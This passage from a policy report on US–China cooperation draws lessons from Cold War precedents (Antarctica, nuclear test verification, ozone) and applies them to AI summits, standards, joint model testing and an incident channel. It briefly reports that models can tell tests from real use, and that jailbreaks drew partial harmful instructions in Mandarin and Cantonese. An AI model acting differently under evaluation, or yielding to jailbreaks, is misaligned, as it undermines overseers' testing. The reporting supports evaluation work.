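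The countries, the stations and the rule on claims all carried over from the International Geophysical Year (IGY) to the Antarctic Treaty, which is good evidence for spillover. The IGY also created a problem for the treaty to solve, because Soviet scientists had built stations on land that Australia claimed, and Moscow meant to keep them there. A thaw in Cold War relations explains much less, since the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev issued an ultimatum over West Berlin in November 1958, while diplomats were preparing the treaty. But the wish for a settlement predated the IGY. The United States had proposed international administration of Antarctica in 1948, and Chile had suggested freezing the claims. It also helped that nobody had found anything in Antarctica worth fighting over.

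China's withdrawal from the IGY shows how an invitation can fail. According to *China and the International Geophysical Year* (Wang and Zhang, 2010), which draws on Chinese archives, the Chinese Academy of Sciences agreed to join in 1955, after the Soviet Union did, but warned that taking part would be difficult if Taiwan was included. Its scientists planned observations at 90 weather stations and obtained funding for new instruments. Then the US State Department, alarmed by China's participation, prompted the government in Taiwan to apply. The organisers tried to keep both by dropping the word "national" from their list of members and listing separate Chinese committees for Beijing and Taipei. Beijing still withdrew just before the IGY began.

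Goodwill between the scientists did not prevent this. Sydney Chapman, one of the IGY's leaders, had supervised the doctoral research of the Chinese committee's deputy secretary. The committee's chairman, Zhu Kezhen, argued within his government that China should protest without withdrawing, but the foreign ministry's harder line prevailed. Wang and Zhang think the affair weakened the Chinese scientists who wanted more contact with the West. A year later, at a self-criticism session, Zhu had to list the IGY among his failures.

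Chinese stations continued their observations, and some of the data reached the West through Moscow. Even if China had stayed in, it probably would not have been a founder of the Antarctic Treaty, because it had planned no Antarctic station. China joined the treaty in 1983.

### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they were observing it, but the US Senate had not approved it. Some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately enough, and the Reagan administration reported that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit.

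Much of the dispute was about rock. An underground explosion sends out seismic waves like those of an earthquake. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the general formula that links their magnitude, *M*, to the explosion's power, *q*, in kilotons:

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + *c*

Analysts get *A* and *B* from past explosions of known power, and *c* corrects for the local rock. The American formula was based on tests in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. Waves travel more easily from the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet test looked bigger than an American one of the same power.

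An analyst who leaves out *c* overestimates the explosion's power by a factor of 10^(*c*/*B*). The American values are secret, but if *B* were 0.75 and *c* were 0.3, the factor would be about 2.5, and a legal Soviet test of 100 kilotons would look like an illegal test of 250 kilotons. A similar error occurred in the United States in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

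The Americans needed Soviet explosions of known size or instruments near the Soviet site to get the correction right. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, was the first to get instruments there. In May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The aim, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. American scientists started work that July at Karkaralinsk, near Semipalatinsk (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

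The Soviets also set off chemical explosions of known size so that the scientists could calibrate their instruments. The *Executive Summary* of a 1988 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reproduces a recording made 255 kilometres from one of these explosions, which was 15,000 times weaker than the treaty's limit.

The two governments, meanwhile, disagreed about how to measure nuclear tests. Washington wanted to use CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. Moscow preferred seismic measurement. In December 1987 they agreed to try both methods on explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

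This became the Joint Verification Experiment. On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured the power of an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk. Specialists measured the explosions from both the shock wave close to the bomb and seismic waves, so they could compare the two methods. The two governments also told each other the power of five earlier tests. According to a White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), Washington hoped to give Moscow the information it needed to accept CORRTEX. After the second explosion, the White House said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and not intrusive (Reagan Library).

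The experiment helped to settle the argument over methods. The 1990 verification protocols allowed both methods and gave them equal weight. They also listed three Soviet seismic stations whose data the Americans could use. Cochran (1990) notes in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* that two of these, at Arti and Obninsk, came from the private project, which the US government had begun to fund in 1988. He worked for the NRDC and had reason to stress its achievements, but the stations are listed in the protocols.

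Cochran says that stations inside the Soviet Union cut the uncertainty of seismic estimates from a factor of two to about 15 per cent. Before that, a reading of 150 kilotons could have meant anything from 75 to 300. The charge of Soviet cheating also weakened. By May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment had found Soviet tests consistent with the limit. The joint experiment then gave analysts a direct check on the correction for rock, although the US government kept the results secret.

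Better US-Soviet relations clearly mattered too. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* attributes the experiment to the improvement in relations that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. That improvement probably also explains why Moscow let private American scientists near a nuclear test site. But friendlier leaders still needed better measurements to tell a 100-kiloton explosion from a 250-kiloton one. Better relations made it possible to develop the measurement tools that the protocols then used.

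Van der Vink and Paine doubt that verification was ever the real obstacle to further limits. They argue that several American administrations wanted to keep testing, and that opponents of a complete ban exaggerated the uncertainties to delay it. Both authors worked for organisations involved in the seismic project, but Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan official, made much the same point in a 1988 article that Cochran quotes. He wrote that the more time was "wasted" on monitoring techniques, the easier it would be to hold off a comprehensive ban.

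The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it took effect that December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiment for this. But when President George H. W. Bush's administration submitted the treaty to the Senate, it said that any further limits would have to wait until the treaty had been in effect for an unspecified period. The new tools had removed an objection to an agreement that both countries said they were already observing, but the administration still did not want a stricter one.

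### The ozone layer

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to cooperate on research into the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The convention set no limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the industrial chemicals that scientists suspected of destroying the layer. Two and a half years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

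The smaller agreement resulted partly from a failed attempt at the larger one, although advocates of gradual cooperation often cite this sequence. Governments had been negotiating since 1982, and some had wanted to adopt limits in Vienna. The United States and its partners favoured a ban on CFCs in aerosol sprays, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. Unable to agree, they signed the convention without limits and asked the United Nations Environment Programme to continue the talks.

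The Vienna Convention gave negotiators a mandate, a timetable and a legal framework for the Montreal Protocol, and many of the same people worked on both agreements, which is a kind of spillover. But in May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, announced its support for international limits. Either development might have led to an agreement without the convention, which took effect a year after governments adopted the protocol.

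Better relations between rivals explain little in this case. The United States and the Soviet Union joined both agreements, but the hardest bargaining was between the United States and its European allies. The case is therefore better evidence of how to keep negotiations going than of how rivals come to trust each other.

### A handshake in orbit

The Apollo-Soyuz flight created the kind of goodwill that might have been expected to lead to larger agreements. In July 1975 an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit, and their commanders, Thomas Stafford and Alexei Leonov, shook hands before a worldwide television audience. The crews had trained in each other's countries and learned each other's languages. Stafford and Leonov remained friends until Leonov's death.

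The two countries did not fly another joint crewed mission until 1994, when a Russian cosmonaut travelled on an American space shuttle. In the late 1970s they had discussed docking a shuttle with a Soviet space station, but relations worsened, and the United States let the space agreement expire, along with others, over martial law in Poland.

Apollo-Soyuz also produced a docking system, designed by engineers from both countries, in which either craft could play the active part. A later Russian version joined the American shuttle to the Mir space station in 1995. The design saved work once both governments wanted joint flights again, but for almost twenty years it had not led them to seek any. Improved relations explain both the 1975 flight and the return to cooperation after the Cold War.

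### Tools and goodwill

| Smaller step and what followed | Had relations improved first? | What carried over | Did the later step need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Geophysical Year, then Antarctic Treaty | Not much | Participants, stations and the rule on claims | Largely |
| Seismic stations and Joint Verification Experiment, then test-ban protocols | Yes | Stations and methods | Yes |
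| Vienna Convention, then Montreal Protocol | Not the main issue | Negotiators, mandate and legal framework | Partly |
| Apollo-Soyuz, then joint flights in the 1990s | Yes, both times | Docking design | Partly, after a gap of almost 20 years |

These cases are stronger evidence for cooperation that produces a tool than for cooperation that produces goodwill. This is clearest in the nuclear case, where negotiators adopted particular stations and methods. A rule can also be a tool, and one about territorial claims may have been the IGY's most useful contribution to the Antarctic Treaty. But four well-known cases are a small sample, and governments were quicker to use these tools when they already wanted the larger agreement.

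People who took part in joint work often value the personal contact most. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, called the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists the experiment's main result. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, cooperation between the two countries' weapons scientists began there and in the talks that followed. It grew into a much larger programme in the 1990s, after the collapse of the Soviet Union gave both governments an urgent reason to secure nuclear material. Goodwill seems to have helped scientists move quickly once their governments wanted them to.

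Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries, and that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. Yet the two governments did not hold their first dedicated talks on AI until 2024. Contact between researchers may have helped bring about those talks, but if so, it took years.

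### A joint experiment for AI

The low risk of leakage is one reason to start with AI verification research. Another is that any later limit on training would depend on a verification tool that both governments accept. The 2024 and 2026 understandings on human control of military decisions did not produce one.

Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent, and an AI version could follow it closely. An American laboratory would train an ordinary model and record how much computation it used. Chinese visitors and American engineers would estimate that figure side by side, each team with its own instruments, and both teams would then repeat the exercise in China. The visitors would not need to see the model's weights, and the hosts could choose a model that contains no valuable secrets.

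Such an experiment could prevent a dispute like the one over rock. Suppose inspectors estimate computation from the electricity a data centre uses, with a formula based on American chips, and that Chinese chips need twice as much electricity for the same calculation. Inspectors would then estimate a Chinese training run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP at 1.6 × 10²⁴. MIRI's draft treaty sets a limit of 10²⁴, so Washington would accuse Beijing of a violation that had not happened. Training runs of known size on both countries' chips would reveal the error beforehand.

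Universities or private institutes could start this work, as the NRDC did, though they would need official permission to enter data centres. If their instruments proved reliable, the governments could take over the funding and later write the methods into an agreement. A joint statement of concern about AI would give later negotiators much less to build on.

The history of the test ban also suggests that an official who disliked any limit on AI could praise such research and keep asking for more accuracy. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Executive Summary* says that deciding how much verification is enough is partly a political judgement, because it depends on how people weigh a treaty's benefits against the risk of cheating. Cochran thought even the old factor of two was good enough for American security.

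Washington and Beijing could make this kind of delay harder by stating before the experiment how large an error they would accept. If both had said they would accept 30 per cent and the instruments' error was only 20 per cent, an official who still objected would have to give another reason.

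## AI safety research and standards with both rivals taking part

In 2023 Britain invited China to the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, although some British politicians objected. Former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed to" there, according to a South China Morning Post opinion article that supported the invitation. Chinese officials attended both days, but the hosts left them out of a public meeting on security risks.

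China signed the 2023 Bletchley summit's declaration along with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories express concern about misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and resolve to support an "internationally inclusive network" of safety research. The declaration contains little that China could have broken, because it sets no deadlines and requires no tests.

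| Summit | United States | China | Main result for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | A regular scientific report on AI safety |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Attended but did not sign | A network of government safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | China launched its counterpart to the institutes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Voluntary initiatives |

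At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the European Union agreed to build the network. China attended but did not join them, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). One Chinese company, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), was among the 16 that made a voluntary safety pledge there, China Daily reports.

Nine months later in Paris, China signed the summit statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The United States then signed the New Delhi declaration, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* considers this noteworthy given its absence in Paris. The New Delhi text had 91 signatories within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), and ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists Russia among them. But Daily Sabah's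 *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

The declarations went from 29 signatories to 91 without requiring more of anyone, and by Downs and colleagues' measure they have almost no depth. The report and the network that grew out of the summits have mattered more.

### What scientists from both countries have written

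The *International AI Safety Report* summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what dangers it poses and how developers can manage them. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). China, 28 other countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated experts to its advisory panel. The US government backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

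Americans still worked on it. The writers include researchers from Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation. Two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were senior advisers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed drafts, but no large Chinese developer is listed among the industry reviewers, so the companies that know most about Chinese models had little chance to correct the drafts' claims about them.

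The report gives officials in Washington and Beijing a common account of the evidence. For example, Bengio and colleagues warn that safety testing before release has become less reliable because more models can distinguish a test from real use. American and Chinese officials could start from that finding without arguing over whose laboratory discovered it. But the report makes no policy recommendations, and it is hard to name a decision by either government that depended on it.

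The International Dialogues on AI Safety go further, because attending scientists can recommend whatever they like. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* reports that each of the first three meetings led to a joint statement and that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has been closely involved. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

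People outside the Dialogues have also taken up the idea of red lines. In October 2025, a group of former officials, academics and business people from both countries recommended that their governments promote red lines together at the United Nations. Their agreement, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), also called for official talks on testing methods. Eleven months later, Washington and Beijing agreed to regular AI talks. This is weak evidence of the group's influence, since both governments were also worried about the year's accidents, but the group had at least prepared an agenda that officials could use.

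Researchers from China, the United States and Europe agreed on priorities for AI safety research in Singapore in April 2025. Briefly's *Singapore's Vision for AI Safety Bridges the US-China Divide* summarises the resulting Singapore Consensus, which calls for joint research on the risks of frontier models, safer ways of building them and methods of controlling the most advanced systems. A second edition followed in 2026. A list of priorities can help a funder choose between projects, but researchers still need money, and often their governments' permission, to carry out a project with a rival.

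The United Nations has the widest membership but the least American support. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue between governments on AI. In February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa have since presented the panel's preliminary report. According to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, the panel does not make policy recommendations or cover military uses of AI. It therefore leaves out the dangers that the United States and China are most likely to clash over.

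These documents broadly agree, partly because the same people helped write them. Bengio had a leading role in all four projects, and Yao took part in the Dialogues and advised on the safety report. Their agreement shows that a group of senior scientists in both countries sees the dangers similarly, but it is much weaker evidence of what the two governments, or most engineers at DeepSeek and OpenAI, believe.

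### How rivals write a standard

In July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for standards on model testing, risk identification and liability that countries would recognise in common, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026). He was speaking in Shanghai at the conference where China launched its own AI organisation. American and Chinese engineers already write AI standards together in SC 42, a committee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up in 2017.

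The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, and each has one vote. The American body, ANSI, runs the secretariat. The committee held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018 under a chair who worked for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

Suppose ANSI wanted a common scale for the severity of AI accidents. Under ISO and IEC rules, it would have to go through these steps:

1. ANSI submits a proposal, and the members normally have 12 weeks to vote. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least five countries must offer experts to do the work.
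2. The experts write a working draft. They take part as individuals, so an American and a Chinese engineer may side with each other against colleagues from home.
3. The committee circulates the draft for at least eight weeks. China's body might comment, for instance, that the scale treats a leak of data as less serious than it should. The experts answer every comment and revise the draft until nobody maintains a serious objection.
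4. National bodies vote on the revised draft for 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the committee members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. If the draft still needs technical changes, the members vote again for eight weeks. ISO and IEC then publish the standard, and the committee reviews it within five years.

The voting and comment periods for a standard alone add up to 40 weeks, and the whole project often takes about three years. SC 42 worked on its AI terminology standard from 2018 to 2022. Nobody has to follow a finished standard unless a law or a contract requires it.

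Frontier models change a great deal in that time. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. If the length of those tasks tripled every year, it would reach more than 13 hours in three years. A standard that listed particular test tasks would probably be out of date before the final vote.

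Standards on how a company should organise its work go out of date more slowly. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how organisations should assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks and keep records. Auditors can certify companies that meet it, and they certified Anthropic in January 2025. China has issued a national version, so companies in both countries can use a document that both countries' experts helped to write, which is more than any summit declaration has achieved. But the certificate covers only a company's management, so a certified company can still release a dangerous model.

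Rivals keep attending mainly because their companies want to sell abroad. If American experts stopped coming, SC 42 would carry on, and foreign customers might then require American companies to meet a standard those companies had no part in writing. The United States faced this problem after it restricted dealings with Huawei in 2019. Some American companies held back in standards meetings because they were unsure whether they could legally discuss technology with Huawei's engineers. In 2020 the Commerce Department changed the rule to allow these discussions.

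States also compete in standards bodies, and critics of cooperation can cite examples. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were shaping facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, whose standards developing countries often adopt as policy. A company whose methods become the standard has a head start on its competitors and may collect patent fees. Beijing encourages its companies to take part partly for these reasons.

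Under SC 42's voting rules, if 32 member countries voted on a draft, at least 22 would have to approve it and no more than eight could oppose it. Neither Washington nor Beijing could pass a standard alone, or block one without eight other countries. A government that worries about Chinese influence therefore has more reason to send good engineers than to stay away. Both sides can also benefit from a standard they competed over. Although both countries restrict 5G equipment on security grounds, the 2025 Track 2 group wanted common standards for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, so that each country's companies could sell more to the other.

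### Three joint tests

The network that began in Seoul has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement.

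The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first test in October and November 2024. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each put the same public questions to Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta. Staff met weekly to compare their work. The table gives the model's scores from each institute, out of 100.

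| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, at first | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after the teams compared code | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

At first, Singapore's testers seemed to have found almost three times as many mistakes in mathematics as the Americans. The three teams then shared their code and records and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how each team's software extracted the final answer and to limits on answer length. In reading comprehension, the Americans got a higher score after giving the model more detailed instructions and asking it to reason step by step.

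Such differences would matter a good deal between rivals. Suppose Washington and Beijing had agreed that any model scoring above 80 on a test of dangerous ability needed extra safeguards. If the scores differed as they did for reading comprehension, American testers would report that a model had scored above 80, while testers using the British method would report that it had not. Each government might accuse the other of manipulating the result. Much of the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests arose from a similar problem of method.

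In the second exercise, eight countries and the European Union tested how well two models' safeguards worked in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants translated more than 6,000 prompts about matters such as violent crime and privacy, and that human reviewers checked the verdicts of another AI model acting as judge. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, and those against jailbreaks were the weakest. In several languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. Vij and colleagues caution that most languages had only a few reviewers and one test run.

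The network published its third exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one agent behaved safely in about 57 per cent of tasks in its best language, and the other in about 35 per cent. The best rate in the earlier test of conversation was about 99 per cent, though the models and tasks were different. The AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in roughly a quarter of cases and were usually too lenient.

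Britain, Australia and the European Union also tested two agents' hacking skills. Faults in the test computers affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks the agents failed, so the results may have understated the agents' abilities. A government that relied on such a test could wrongly conclude that a model was safe to release.

The network has begun to turn these lessons into guidance for outside testers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members finished their first joint guidance around the time of a 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guidance explains how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, bring out a model's full ability and find faults in the test. Anyone, including a Chinese laboratory, can use it.

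American participation seems to have declined. The United States helped lead the first test but is not among the named participants in the second or third. It remains a member of the network, and the new guidance builds on a document from its National Institute of Standards and Technology. None of the three tests had a named Chinese participant, so the network has not yet produced a joint result by American and Chinese testers.

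### Whether to admit China or build a bridge

It is unclear why China was outside the network from the start. DigiChina suggests several possible reasons, including slow bureaucracy in Beijing, the organisers' preference for like-minded countries, and Chinese fear of an embarrassing rejection. ChinaTalk's *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?* points out that China's failure to sign in Seoul was not an obstacle in itself, since Kenya had not signed either and was still invited. Individual Chinese experts attended some of the meetings around the network's launch in San Francisco in November 2024.

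China then launched its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), on the sidelines of the Paris summit. It brings together eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* calls it a loose network without a secretariat. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that it mainly represents China abroad and does not test frontier models. Several of its members do test models, however, and some of their work covers catastrophic risks, such as models helping people make dangerous chemicals.

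CnAISDA has since brought testers together at a closed workshop on evaluation and standards, held in Shanghai in July 2026. More than 70 people came, including visitors from the United States, Britain and Singapore, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Yao told the participants that open methods and reproducible tests would build trust. They discussed recognising one another's standards, but the institute's account mentions no joint test.

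Full membership would give China a share in writing the rules that testers apply to Chinese models, as Cai Cuihong asks. It would also help the network. Australia tested models in Mandarin for the second exercise, but Chinese institutions have far more native speakers and know more about how people in China try to get round a model's safeguards. The three exercises used public or translated test questions and mostly models that anyone can download, so China could have joined them with little risk of leakage.

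But members may not want all their work to be that open. Canada's institute generally favours transparency but still wants testers to withhold details of biological, chemical and cyber tests that others could misuse. With a Chinese delegate in every meeting, members would probably move sensitive discussions elsewhere, making the network less valuable to the countries already in it. The United States might take even less part than it does now, or leave, in which case the network would still include only one of the two rivals.

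A separate project linking the network and China would avoid these problems. Singapore, which led two of the exercises and is on good terms with both governments, could invite an American institute and one or two of CnAISDA's members to repeat the 2024 test on an American and a Chinese model, both free to download. Before starting, each team would write down its instructions to the models, limits on answer length and scoring method. Afterwards the teams would exchange code and publish both their first and their corrected scores.

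Experts in both countries have already said they want something similar. The 2025 Track 2 group thought compatible evaluation methods were a realistic near-term goal, but uniform standards were not. Its Chinese members included Gong Ke, who later called in Hong Kong for mandatory incident reporting. The 2024 test took less than two months, while SC 42 needs 40 weeks for votes and comments alone. A method that worked for both sides could then go to SC 42 as a proposal.

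The bridge would also postpone an argument over membership. In the 1950s, Beijing withdrew from the International Geophysical Year because of a dispute over who could represent China. A single test would not require a decision about China's status, and if it went badly, nobody would have to expel a member.

If the bridge were permanent, China might come to resent being a guest while others wrote the guidance. The network could reduce that risk by saying in advance what would lead to a closer role. For example, it might offer observer status to any institution that had completed two joint exercises and published its methods. Some of CnAISDA's members could probably meet those conditions within a year or two if the American side agreed to take part.

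## US–China government talks and the AI incident channel

A joint test by American and Chinese institutes would need permission from both governments, which have rarely met to discuss AI. Their officials held one session dedicated to AI in Geneva in May 2024 and another in New York in September 2026. In New York they worked on a channel for warning each other about AI accidents, and within a week their leaders promised to set one up.

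### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to the Geneva talks at a summit in November 2023. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua listed AI's risks and global governance among the topics, according to SecurityWeek's *China and US Envoys Will Hold First Top-Level Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. The foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese one, with support from the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In Geopolitechs' view, China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington wanted a specialised discussion of risk.

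At the meeting, China complained about chip controls and the United States about the misuse of AI, including by China, but the two sides made no decisions and issued no joint statement, China-US Focus reports. That August, Jake Sullivan met Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Beijing. The Chinese summary of their meeting pointed to another round of AI talks (Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024)), but none took place before Biden left office.

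Biden's last meeting with Xi, in Lima in November 2024, produced a statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed that AI should not make that decision. It is unclear how much the Geneva talks contributed to the statement.

### From Beijing to New York

According to Geopolitechs, the Trump administration was lukewarm about safety talks at first, and negotiations over AI centred on chips. That changed when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. The White House had made no formal announcement. Trump told Fox News that he wanted guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other". Bessent told CNBC that the two countries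 would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

The session took place four months later, during the eighth round of trade talks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) places that round in New York. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks, chaired the session.

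An advantage of this arrangement is that the trade negotiators meet often and have their leaders' attention. But it also makes officials who are bargaining over tariffs and chips responsible for AI safety. Cooperation between rivals has tended to last when they kept it separate from their other disputes, and the US–China trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

### Two versions of one agreement

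The White House published its account of the Washington summit late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. The table compares the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), with the text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

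| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

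Trump wrote after the talks that Xi seemed to like the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference is harmless for now, but a later official could take the term literally and decide that an accident with an ordinary model does not count.

The wording on dates leaves some room too. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one.

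The two texts describe the channel in almost the same words, and both contain only a promise to create it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News (2026), in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts it consulted thought the new working groups could help contain disputes.

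Shortly before the formal talks, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). An incident channel fits that position because it does not limit what either country builds.

### Shenzhen and a session nobody has confirmed

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries had agreed to establish the direct channel, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV, describes the channel as something the Americans hoped to build with China. The channel therefore still seems to have been at the planning stage more than six weeks after the summit.

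The Commerce Department's chip rule followed on 16 November and covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Before the rule, a Chinese laboratory that could not buy a chip might still have trained a model on one abroad. Trump and Xi still met three days later. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes an hour-long meeting with warm words from both men.

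Bessent afterwards praised an unwritten understanding that a human must be involved in any major military operation. That understanding goes further than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account of what Xi told Trump, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), mentions human control of AI but not military use. "Involved" could also mean very little. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless their governments define which decisions people must make.

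The next session of the AI dialogue was due that month. A short report in Taiwan's United Daily News said that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing for it through the trade talks. On 24 November, a caption to Gilad Abiri's article in Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, still gave the date only as November. On 3 December, Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

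It is therefore not known whether the session took place. The lack of an announcement by 3 December is little evidence either way. The new US–China Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry mentioned it six days later, on 19 November. With the same delay, a session on 27 November would have been mentioned on 3 December.

### What counts as an incident

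The most detailed plan for the channel comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, 2026) proposes that civilian agencies voluntarily exchange technical facts about dangers both countries share. The exchange would cover malfunctions, loss of control and thefts by outsiders, but not attacks that one state attributes to the other.

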